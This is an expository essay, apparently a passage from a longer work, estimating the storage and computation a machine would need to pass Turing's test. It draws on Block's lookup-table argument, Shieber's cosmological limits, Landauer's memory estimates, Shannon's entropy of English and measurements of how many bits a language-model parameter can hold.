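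By January 1952 Turing was taking speed more seriously. Newman said that engineers were most unlikely ever to make computers more than a thousand or two times faster, and Turing conceded that the real technical difficulty lay in the "time factor". But he answered that brains can do these things in a reasonable time, which seemed to suggest that the difficulties might not be so bad. This reply has the same weakness as the margin of safety. A brain answers promptly with billions of cells working together, so its speed does not show that a computer doing one thing at a time can keep up. Newman was much too pessimistic about the engineers, and computers gained far more speed than either man was counting on.

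### What the billion bits would have to hold

Turing did not say whether his billion bits included working memory, the space a computer uses for intermediate results. His own definition of a computer's store implies that they should, because he compared the store to all the paper a human clerk uses, including both the book of rules and the sheets for calculation. Yet he also estimated that sixty workers would write about a billion digits of program, which would fill the whole store. He may have thought the working space was too small to matter in such a rough calculation.

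The words of a five-minute conversation would fill less than a hundred-thousandth of the machine's store. At sixty words a minute, five minutes of typing comes to 300 words, or about 1,800 characters with spaces. A teleprinter code uses five bits per character, which makes about 9,000 bits. Working out the replies could take much more storage, but Turing gave no figure for it.

He also did not say how much storage learning requires. A child machine that kept every statement, as in his 1951 design, would eventually run out of space. A billion bits hold 200 million characters in teleprinter code. A teacher typing five characters a second for eight hours a day would fill that in less than four years, even if the machine stored nothing else. An education as long as a human child's would require more storage, or some way of discarding most of what the machine had been told.

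Turing's view that computers need not become faster implies a rough limit on the number of operations in a conversation, though he also gave no figure for this. In 1947 he said the ACE would take 32 microseconds to add two numbers and rather more than two milliseconds to multiply them. In five minutes it could do at most about nine million additions, or fewer than 150,000 multiplications.

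## Could a machine pass by looking up its answers in a table?

In theory, a machine could hold a conversation with almost no processing by looking up each reply in a table, if someone had already written a reply to everything the interrogator might type. Philosophers have used this machine as an argument against Turing's test, because it would converse well without doing anything that resembles thinking. But the complete table would not fit in the observable universe, so any real machine that passes must compute its replies from less stored data.

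### One stored reply for everything

In a 1956 passage that Shieber quotes, the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy objected that a machine could satisfy Turing's definition of thinking just by storing a suitable response to every possible input. They thought a definition should also consider how the machine arrives at its responses.

Block worked the idea out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a clever, well-funded team of programmers preparing for a test that lasts an hour. They list every string of sentences that a person could type in that time and keep those that read as conversations in which the second speaker always responds sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string. After the interrogator replies, it looks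 for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

Block's second version stores the replies as a tree. The interrogator's first sentence selects a branch leading to a single reply, which then has a branch for each sentence the interrogator might type next. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that the table must also store the timing of each keystroke. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and an interrogator would notice a witness who answered both at the same speed.

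Block concluded that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it in the list. Block compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but that isn't evidence that he is clever.

Block concluded from this that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He accepted that intelligent beings, such as Martians, might have minds that work quite differently from ours, and claimed only that some processes are too simple to count. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, instead attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour.

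### How fast the table grows

The tree version branches only at the interrogator's turns, because the machine has one reply ready at each point. The table's size therefore depends on how many different things the interrogator might type. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so *n* characters of ordinary questions can take about 2<sup>*n*</sup> forms, and each extra character doubles the table.

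After 405 characters, the number of cases is

2<sup>405</sup> ≈ 10<sup>122</sup>

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites the same number, 10<sup>122</sup> bits, as a rough cosmological limit on the information in any observable process. An interrogator who types sixty words a minute reaches 405 characters in just over a minute. If the interrogator types for half of a five-minute game, the questions total about 900 characters and the table needs 10<sup>271</sup> entries.

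A lookup table that fit in Turing's billion bits could handle only one short question, such as "How long is your hair?" At 100 bits per reply, the table would hold ten million entries, enough to cover about 23 characters of questions in total.

One bit per character is an average for ordinary English, but an interrogator can type something unusual, and estimates that allow for more of what a person could type are much larger. For a one-hour test, Block started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. A hundred such sentences give 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. The tree version needs only about the square root of that number if the interrogator types half the sentences. McDermott let the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly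 common words, and found more than 10<sup>367</sup> possibilities for a single turn. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) counted every sequence of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, including nonsense.

| Source of the estimate | What the table has to cover | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per character | 405 characters of questions | 10<sup>122</sup> |
| One bit per character | 900 characters of questions, as in a five-minute game | 10<sup>271</sup> |
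| Choi | Any 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10<sup>400</sup> |
| Block's figures, tree version | One hour, with 50 sensible sentences from the interrogator | 10<sup>750</sup> |
| McDermott | One hour, with 50 turns of up to 500 characters | About 10<sup>17,500</sup> |

McDermott's total is slightly too low by his own figures, since fifty turns with 10<sup>367</sup> possibilities each give 10<sup>18,350</sup>. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because even the smallest number in the table is too large to be feasible.

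Block thought some shortcuts might help. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The machine could imitate a witness who rambles or loses the thread, as many people would in a long test. It could also combine a few small trees with tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that picked out keywords and turned people's statements into questions. The smaller vocabulary doesn't help much by itself, since choosing 100 words freely from 850 still gives about 10<sup>293</sup> sequences.

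McDermott's answer to the tricks is more important. Suppose the interrogator types, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A complete table needs a separate branch for every name the interrogator might have given. A program can store the name, insert it when needed, and use one branch for every name. But this is ordinary programming, and a machine that uses enough of these tricks to fit in the universe is no longer a lookup table. Nobody has shown that the tricks would all be trivial, and McDermott thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims they would be.

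### How long could the largest table last?

In his 2007 paper Shieber calculated how long a test a table could survive if it used all the storage in the universe. He assumed one bit in each cell of space about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across, the scale below which physics gives no way to store anything. For the size of the universe, he took a cube whose sides are as long as the distance light travels in 15 billion years. This gives 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which he rounded up to 10<sup>200</sup>. The longest series of questions that such a table can cover is

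log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>200</sup>) ≈ 664 bits

At one bit per character, that is about 130 words, which take less than a minute to say at 200 words a minute. Errors in the cosmology barely change this result, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of bits the universe can hold. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the table could cover only about four minutes of speech.

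*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refined the calculation. With a newer figure for the age of the universe, the limit is 36.6 seconds, and making the universe ten times older adds only 0.6 seconds. But most of a universe-sized memory would be useless, because a signal from it could not arrive before the test ended. Counting only the storage near enough to respond in time reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, regardless of the universe's age. Work on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume, which reduces the limit to 18 seconds. A machine a mile in radius that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would reach its limit at 5.6 seconds.

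Shieber argued that such a short exchange is not a Turing test. But his times are for continuous speech, and Turing's interrogator types. By Shieber's figures, a person produces about 300 to 450 characters in 18 to 27 seconds of speech. Typing them at sixty words a minute, with half the time spent on the replies, would take around two minutes. The limit for a typed game is therefore longer than Shieber's times, but still well under the five minutes in Turing's prediction.

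### What a pass can prove

The size of the universe matters only if an interrogator can tell that a machine could answer questions nobody has asked. Passing one test shows only that a machine had replies to the questions in that test, which it could have stored in very little space. Shieber addresses this problem with the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a verifier asks unpredictable questions until there is almost no chance that the other party, the prover, is succeeding by luck.

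His example involves two large networks of points and lines. The prover claims that they are different networks, not the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly chooses one of them, shuffles its points and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are the same, the prover can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

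Shieber treats the Turing test in a similar way. He supposes, for illustration, that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible series of questions. The interrogator picks *k* of these at random and tries them. If a machine lacks the general capacity, its chance of responding sensibly to more than three-quarters of the sample is less than

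e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>

This is about one in 500 with 100 trials and one in 10<sup>27</sup> with 1,000. A machine that does this well almost certainly has replies to at least half of all the possible questions. If the questions are long enough, a table of that many replies would not fit in the universe, so the machine must be working out its replies in some more compact way.

The argument works only if the interrogator asks questions that the machine's makers could not have predicted. Many real interrogators begin with a greeting and go on to ask about the weather or the witness's job, so a table of answers to common questions might last longer than Shieber's calculation allows. But an interrogator can easily prevent this by asking Turing's own addition question with random numbers. Two numbers of up to five digits make 10<sup>10</sup> possible sums, and thirteen such sums in a row make 10<sup>130</sup>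 possible series of questions, which is more than Aaronson's cosmological limit.

The need for secrecy also means that a transcript is much weaker evidence for a reader than the conversation was for the interrogator. A reader cannot tell whether the interrogator chose the questions freely or kept to subjects the machine was known to handle well. Shieber says researchers in his field have learnt for this reason to distrust published samples of what their colleagues' programs can do.

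Shieber presents interactive proof as an analogy for the test, not a strict mathematical description of it. He claims only to have answered Block's objection, and allows that some other argument might show that a machine could pass without intelligence. A program too small to be a complete table could still be much simpler than a mind.

### Does an impossible machine count?

Block had anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every possible case, so a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it. He added that the machine might be physically possible if matter can be divided without limit, because its tapes could then fit inside a head. Shieber replies that the limit from quantum gravity applies however finely matter divides, but this affects only Block's suggestion that the machine might be physically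 possible.

Block and Shieber can both be right. Block shows that good conversation and intelligence are not the same thing by definition, and Shieber shows that good conversation is strong evidence against a memorised table. Turing declined to define thinking, so Block's argument leaves his proposal largely intact. Estimating how much computation a real machine needs also depends on the physical limits.

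When the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper in 1978, he suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly "in a way that averts exponential explosion of search". Block objected that this gives up the original idea, because it concedes that the inner process matters. He also asked what "averts" means. If it means postponing the explosion until after the test, some variant of his machine might qualify. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, since our brains may also use methods that would fail on long enough tasks.

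Block's last complaint was that the amendment is ad hoc, and that other counterexamples would require further amendments. He described a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. This computer would need no exponential search, but Block doubted that it would be thinking. Shieber disagrees that the amendment is ad hoc. He points out that the storage in Block's lookup-table machine grows exponentially, and that a ban on exponential storage is a precise way of requiring that the machine has not memorised its answers.

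David Dowe and Alan Hájek made a similar demand in the late 1990s. According to McDermott, they wanted any machine that takes the test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. Choi turns this into a formula: the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give, divided by the length of its full description. Under this definition, a system memorises if its description must grow as it gives more answers, and it knows a subject if a fixed description covers more and more of that subject. A multiplication table counts as memorisation, while long multiplication is knowledge.

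Choi's definition oddly implies that an electronic circuit that adds 64-bit numbers perfectly does not "know" addition, because longer numbers would require a larger circuit. This makes the definition doubtful as an account of intelligence, but it does capture what is wrong with the table. The table needs more storage for every new question, whereas a person who has learnt to converse can answer new questions without a larger brain.

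McDermott argues that the table might be intelligent after all. Compilers often speed up programs by "unrolling" loops, so that a step repeated three times is written out three times. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind so well that it is as intelligent as she is, and that it runs in a loop, reading a message, reacting to it and updating what it knows. Since the test lasts an hour and messages have a maximum length, the loop can run in only finitely many ways. With unlimited space, a compiler could unroll it into a separate branch for every possible message at every turn, and the result would be the lookup table. No step of the unrolling changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent.

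The ease of looking up a reply is not enough to judge the table by, because the compiler would first have to work out the model's reply on every branch, which comes close to running the model on each one. Any thinking might then take place while the compiler builds the table, and none while the table is in use. McDermott's example still shows how a machine can exchange processing for storage. The compact program and the table give the same answers, but the program works out each reply as it is needed, while the table has to store every reply, including those nobody will ever ask for.

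### The size of Searle's rulebook

The same issue affects a better-known argument by the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a man who speaks only English sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program does not either.

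The computer scientists Hector Levesque and Ian Parberry are among those who brought computing resources into this debate. As Aaronson summarises this kind of reply, Searle's story leads people to imagine a simple rulebook, like the giant table. Such a table would understand nothing, but it also could not exist. A compact rulebook that worked quickly would need ways to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, which makes it much less obvious that nothing in the room understands. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) describes Parberry's version, which holds that computation takes resources in any imaginable world. The table grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so a man with ordinary mental powers could not find the answers in time to fool anyone.

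A rulebook that listed the sum of every pair of numbers up to ten digits long would need 10<sup>20</sup> entries, while the rules for adding and carrying fit on a page. Choi argues that any finite rulebook must contain such rules, because there are infinitely many sums. This is true if questions can be of any length. But a test with a time limit allows only a finite number of sums, so a table could in principle list them all, though it would be extremely large.

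These replies are convincing against anyone who pictures the rulebook as a list of answers, but less so against Searle, who could say that the man still understands no Chinese when he follows efficient rules. Aaronson finds the argument very interesting but is reluctant to conclude that efficiency makes a program conscious. The argument does show that the rulebook must contain much of the structure of the subjects it covers, whether or not that amounts to understanding.

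### Does an efficient program have to exist?

The table is too large to build, which leaves open whether anything smaller would work. Aaronson approaches this question through the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer following fixed rules can reach. If that made it impossible for a computer to pass, it would be because human conversation is uncomputable, meaning that no program could produce it, however much time and storage it had.

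Aaronson uses the lookup table to show that a conversation of limited length cannot be uncomputable. People decide that they are talking to another person after exchanging a limited amount of information, which he generously caps at 10<sup>20</sup> bits. The number of possible conversations up to that length is enormous but finite, so a finite table can list each one together with what a particular person would say next. A program that consults this table therefore exists in the mathematical sense.

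Sceptics who think no machine could pass must therefore make a claim about resources. Aaronson suggests they could claim that any program that passes needs time, storage or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. The astronomically large table would then be roughly the best possible program. This claim is not obviously false, but Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for it and saw little hope of a proof. When he wrote in 2011, mathematicians had not even proved that P and NP are different. That conjecture holds that some problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as large Sudoku puzzles, cannot be solved efficiently.

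The most obvious reason to doubt the sceptics' claim is that the human brain can hold a conversation despite its limited size. If a computer can imitate what the brain does with a reasonable amount of computation, then an efficient program exists. Anyone who denies this has to claim that the brain does something computers can imitate only with an enormous amount of computation. Aaronson considers whether people might be able to solve problems that are infeasible for computers, but the usual examples suggest the opposite. Factoring large numbers, for instance, is hard for computers and even harder for people.

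By McDermott's figures, a conversation has 10<sup>17,500</sup> possible positions, but a program needs only about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes, to keep track of its place among them. The table is enormous because of the rules for getting from each position to the next reply. Sensible replies have a great deal of regularity, as the example of Pradeep's name illustrates, and a program can be small to the extent that it uses this regularity. If the replies were random, no set of rules would be much shorter than the table.

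Aaronson also credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with pointing out a subtler possibility, that an efficient program exists but finding it would take exponential resources. A computer could then simulate a brain efficiently, but people might never write the program. Turing's plan to educate a child machine depends on the program being easier to find than that, since the plan doesn't involve searching through all possible programs.

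### Claims that human language is intractable

Some recent arguments about language models are about exactly these limits. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them by what they claim about human-level language:

- No computer can produce it.
- A computer could produce it, but only with infeasible resources.
- An efficient program exists, but language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data.
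- Language models are unable to represent what it requires.
- Producing language is not a computational process at all.

The lookup-table argument refutes the first claim for conversations of limited length. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument from the "frame problem" is an example of the second. The frame problem is that of reasoning about what an action changes and what it leaves alone. It is intractable in general, and Fodor held that thinking requires solving it. But Guerzhoy notes that nobody claims people always solve it exactly, so it may not stop a machine that only has to do as well as a person.

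Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" describes something closer to the lookup table. Guerzhoy reads it as a comparison with *n*-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. The simplest such model is a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence. It cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, and it needs exponentially more data as the sequences get longer. If language models worked this way, they would have the same problem as Block's machine.

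Language models are far too small to be complete tables. A trillion parameters at sixteen bits each is 16 trillion bits. At 100 bits per reply, a table of that size would cover about 37 characters of questions, or six words. Language models have kept up conversations for whole tests, using the same parameters however long the conversation. They may have memorised many common phrases, but they cannot have memorised a reply to every conversation, so they must use regularities in the language.

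Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments depend on the third claim, about learning. The most ambitious is from Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that systems like today's language models cannot feasibly learn to match human intelligence, and offered a mathematical proof. According to Guerzhoy, they proved only that, under standard assumptions, some patterns are too hard for such systems to learn. They would also have to show that human language is one of those patterns, and he thinks their proof does not. If he is right, human language could still be easy enough for such systems to learn, just as the existence of unbreakable codes would not prove that nobody can learn French.

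Guerzhoy also questions whether sceptics should assume that P and NP are different. He argues that since physical processes on Earth produced human beings, if producing a creature that can talk is an intractable problem, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This goes too far, because a problem that is intractable in general can still have many easy cases, so one success on Earth would not show that P equals NP. But his example does count against Kalai's possibility, since evolution produced an efficient system for conversation without a search through every alternative.

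The training of language models is more direct evidence. Developers have used existing computers and a finite amount of text to train programs that pass conversational tests. Claims that a machine would need exponential resources to produce such conversation, or to learn how, are therefore wrong for tests of the length and difficulty that models have passed. This does not refute van Rooij and colleagues on human intelligence as a whole, which covers much more than typed conversation. It also does not rule out exponential growth in the required resources that becomes serious only in much longer or harder tests.

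## How much must a machine know to hold a conversation?

A machine that works out its replies can be far smaller than one that looks them up in a table, but it still has to store knowledge such as the meanings of words and facts about the world. Turing guessed that a billion bits would be enough but did not explain how he got that number. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer got about the same figure by measuring how much people remember.

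### What an adult remembers

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes two earlier estimates of human memory based on the parts of the brain. One allows a few bits for each of the 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> connections between nerve cells. The other, by the mathematician John von Neumann, counts every nerve impulse in a lifetime and comes to 10<sup>20</sup> bits. Neither shows how much a person knows, because the brain is highly redundant and many of its connections may add nothing to memory.

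Landauer, who worked at a telephone research company, treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. He analysed his own and other people's experiments, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short pieces of music. The experimenters tested them minutes or days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, where even a vague memory helps. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to find out how much an intelligent person could guess. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying. The rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

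At that rate, someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day would take in, over seventy years,

2 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 70 years ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits

Forgetting reduces this figure, and Landauer's own estimates were around 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Merkle thinks Landauer's figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Converting test scores into bits requires an assumption about how memory works. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one that Landauer used for pictures. He imagined that each picture leaves a random code in memory and that people recognise a picture when its code is already there. If the codes are short, new pictures will often match old codes by accident. There are 16,384 possible 14-bit codes, for example, so a person who has seen 1,000 pictures would wrongly recognise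 about 6% of new ones. Landauer could therefore estimate the length of the code from the error rate, and he put it at 10 to 14 bits.

Fourteen bits are enough to tell one picture from thousands of others, but too few to store the picture itself. Someone who remembers a photograph of a red bicycle already knows what bicycles look like. Landauer's figure is for what experience adds to a working brain. It leaves out whatever the brain needs to learn and recall anything, as well as skills such as riding the bicycle. When Lawrence Hunter criticised the estimate in 1988, Landauer replied with a paper titled "An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities".

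A billion bits of memory is compatible with 10<sup>15</sup> bits of storage in the brain's connections, because the brain might use a million physical bits for each bit a person can later show they remember. A conversing machine must match what people can show they remember, however the brain stores it.

Landauer's result is also relevant to Turing's doubts about a sighted opponent, whose visual memories a machine would have to match. In Landauer's data, a second spent on pictures added no more to memory than a second spent on words. People may be able to report fairly little about what they have seen, even if the brain uses a lot of its capacity for vision.

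### How much of this is language?

Very little of the billion bits seems to be knowledge of the language itself. Mollica and Piantadosi measured the amount learned by estimating how much a learner's uncertainty about English falls between the start of learning and adulthood. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes.

Word meanings account for 12 million of these bits. The forms of words take 400,000, and a rough idea of how common each word is takes 80,000. Grammar takes only about 700 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi got this figure by counting the ways to group the words of a sentence into phrases. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so identifying the right one takes about 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences that cover a wide range of English constructions.

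The figure for meanings is the least certain. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that a speaker knows 40,000 words and places each one on 300 scales of meaning, at one bit per scale. Other assumptions give from about 550,000 to 40 million bits. They also left out some knowledge that matters in conversation, including which words are likely to follow others and how people hint at things or use context. Even so, their upper estimate for the whole language is only 4% of a billion bits. Most of what an adult knows must be about other things, and an interrogator can ask about any of them.

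### Guessing the next letter

Knowledge also helps people predict text. A reader needs to know both English and geography to supply the next word after "the capital of France is". Shannon measured people's ability to predict text at about the time Turing's paper appeared.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) estimated the entropy of English, the average number of bits per letter in the most efficient possible code. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be log<sub>2</sub> 27, or about 4.8 bits. The entropy of real English is much lower, because some letters are more common than others and the earlier text limits what can follow.

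Shannon showed a person part of an unfamiliar passage and asked them to guess the next letter. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly, and most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the subject kept guessing each character until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 characters, the subject got 79 on the first guess and eight on the second.

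These numbers contain all the information in the passage. Shannon imagined giving them to the subject's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order and could therefore recover the text. But the numbers are much easier to compress than the letters, since most of them are ones. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of letters that take *i* guesses, the entropy *H* lies between two limits:

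Σ *i*(*q<sub>i</sub>* − *q*<sub>*i*+1</sub>) log<sub>2</sub> *i* ≤ *H* ≤ −Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *q<sub>i</sub>*

The upper limit is the most information that a series of guess numbers with those frequencies can carry. The lower limit is the least uncertainty at which an ideal guesser could need that many guesses.

For his main experiment, Shannon took samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When no previous letters are known, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. A subject who had seen the previous 100 letters was right on the first guess 80% of the time. Shannon's bounds on the entropy at that length were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and he concluded that it was on the order of one bit.

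In *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English* (1978), Cover and King had people bet on the next letter instead, because the size of a bet shows how confident a person is. They estimated that the entropy was at most 1.3 bits. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), Matt Mahoney says he thinks this is too high, because gamblers tend to overrate unlikely outcomes. His simulations of Shannon's game gave about one bit, and he adds about a quarter of a bit for capitals and punctuation.

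Language models can now play the same game with much longer texts. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models with one to eight billion parameters. The results were within Shannon's limits at 100 characters, but on text from the web the number of bits per character kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest length they could measure. Shannon had suspected that longer passages would be more predictable. Even at 0.6 bits per character, the lookup-table machine would still be infeasible, because it would need 10<sup>162</sup> entries to cover the 900 characters an interrogator might type in five minutes.

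The entropy of English measures what a well-informed reader still cannot predict, not how much the reader knows, so it goes down as the reader learns more. Before prediction could be used to estimate the storage a conversation requires, someone had to show that a good enough predictor could hold a conversation.

### From prediction to conversation

Mahoney, a computer scientist, made that argument in 1999 and set it out more fully in his rationale for the benchmark. Suppose that a machine can calculate *P*(*s*), the probability that people would produce the text *s*, for every possible text, including whole dialogues. If the conversation so far is *q*, the probability that a person would now give the answer *a* is

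*P*(*a* | *q*) = *P*(*qa*) / *P*(*q*)

The machine chooses its answer at random, giving each possible answer the same probability that a human would give it. If three people in ten would get Turing's addition question wrong, the machine also gets it wrong three times in ten, and makes the same kinds of mistakes. Because its answers are distributed exactly like a human's, the judge can do no better than guess.

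Compression can measure how well a program predicts text, because the best code for a text of probability *P* is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*) bits long. A program that predicts a text better can store it in a smaller file. This gave Mahoney a repeatable test that is easy to run and needs no judges.

Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human witness would answer any question the same way, and that the judge can recognise an answer that differs from theirs. Neither is true of real people, but Mahoney argues that this only helps the machine, because a judge who knows that people differ will forgive some odd answers, and a judge who doesn't notice differences won't notice the machine's. That seems right when the judge and the witness are strangers, though a judge who knew the witness personally would be harder to satisfy.

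The argument is about ideal prediction, and very good prediction may not be enough. Suppose a model is perfect except that, at every character, it gives a probability of one in a thousand to something no person would write. This adds an average of only 0.0014 bits per character when the model is used to compress text. But if it writes 900 characters in a five-minute game, it has a 59% chance of making at least one such slip, and one may be enough for the interrogator to identify it as the machine.

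Mahoney's *P* also covers only the text, so the witness would have to get the typing time right separately. The argument puts no limit on the time or storage needed to calculate *P*.

A machine can pass Turing's test without predicting people perfectly. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, describes optimal compression as a harder problem than the imitation game. In his analysis, the machine wins whenever its answers are closer than the human's to what the judge expects, so a machine that gives typical answers can beat an unusual person. The game should therefore need no more storage than ideal prediction does.

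### Why a gigabyte of text?

In 2006 Mahoney started a contest to compress 10<sup>9</sup> bytes of English Wikipedia. He chose that size partly because, at one bit per character, the text would compress to Turing's figure of 10<sup>9</sup> bits. He also cited Landauer's estimate, and calculated that a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. In practice, a longer text would have been too much for the computers of the time, and would have let programs count phrases instead of learning rules.

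The three figures agree less well than they seem to. At 200 words a minute, a reader takes in about 20 characters a second, or about 20 bits. Landauer's subjects retained two bits a second, so people remember perhaps a tenth of what they read. Reading at 200 words a minute for three hours a day over seventy years comes to 5.5 gigabytes rather than one. Turing was guessing what a machine would need, Landauer was estimating what people remember, and Mahoney was estimating what they read and hear, so agreement to within a factor of ten is about as much as anyone could expect.

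According to *Hyper Text Compression*, a summary of the contest, the best program has reduced the text to 10.7% of its size, counting the program itself. That is 0.86 bits per character, or slightly less than Turing's billion bits in total. Wikipedia's formatting codes are easy to compress, and Mahoney notes that nobody has measured how well people predict this text, so the result does not show that the program predicts better than Shannon's readers. An encyclopaedia also contains very little conversation, so a program that predicts it well may not do well at conversation.

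The contest counts the size of the program because an entrant could otherwise hide the whole text inside it. The essayist Gwern, in *hutter prize*, a page about a related competition that uses the same text, objects that this rule excludes useful models almost automatically. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would need about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The objection is a good one, because any program much larger than a billion bits is bound to lose. The contest therefore assumes Turing's scale and cannot test it.

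### What a parameter can hold

Language models store knowledge in their parameters, and researchers have measured how much fits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and wrote short biographies giving each one's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Because they chose these details at random, they knew exactly how much information each biography contained, which was 47.6 bits plus a few bits for the name. They trained models on the biographies, then used how accurately each model predicted the names and details to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

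Models with between one million and half a billion parameters could store about two bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. To store two bits per parameter, a model had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures it stored about one. With some further training, the models could answer questions such as when a particular person was born, so they had not just memorised sentences.

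In 2025, Morris and colleagues measured how much a language model can memorise. A model trained on ordinary text learns general patterns as well as particular passages, so it is hard to tell how much it has memorised. They therefore trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, and increased the amount of data until the models could store no more. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their 2026 conference paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure.

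The two results are compatible because Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and a few chosen facts, while Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retained about its data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses both results to support a range of two to four bits per parameter. Two other recent measurements are consistent with that range. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to facts about people, and found 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter in models with 10 and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 in models with 50 million. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of parameters added to an existing model and found 2.0 bits per parameter in one case, which may be below the true capacity.

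### A billion bits as a language model

At two bits per parameter, a model that holds a billion bits of facts needs

10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 2 = 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> parameters

A model with half a billion parameters could store about 20 million invented biographies like those in Allen-Zhu and Li's study. The number of parameters needed depends heavily on how the model is trained.

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 10<sup>9</sup> bits |
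|---|---|---|
| Random data (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 280 million |
| Facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 500 million |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1 billion |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, with parameters later rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 1.4 billion |
| Facts seen 100 times, mixed with seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 20 billion |

The twentyfold drop in capacity in the last row could also occur with real training data, much of which contains little worth knowing. But when Allen-Zhu and Li marked the useful text with a special symbol, much as a web address marks an article as coming from Wikipedia, capacity fell by only a factor of two. Showing the model the useful facts more often also helped.

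Turing's figure was for the machine's total storage, and a parameter takes up more space than the knowledge it holds. Allen-Zhu and Li could round each parameter to eight bits without losing any facts, but at four bits the models lost more than half of them. At eight bits each, 500 million parameters occupy four billion bits. A language model that fit into Turing's billion bits would have 125 million parameters and could store about 250 million bits of facts. That is a quarter of Landauer's estimate, but twenty times what Mollica and Piantadosi think a speaker knows about English.

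### Why a working machine may need more, or less

Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned only biographies, so they could use almost all their capacity for facts. A machine that converses also has to follow an argument, do sums, keep its story consistent and decide what to say. Landauer's billion bits do not include these skills. In a language model, the skills share the parameters with the facts, and nobody has a good estimate of how much capacity they take.

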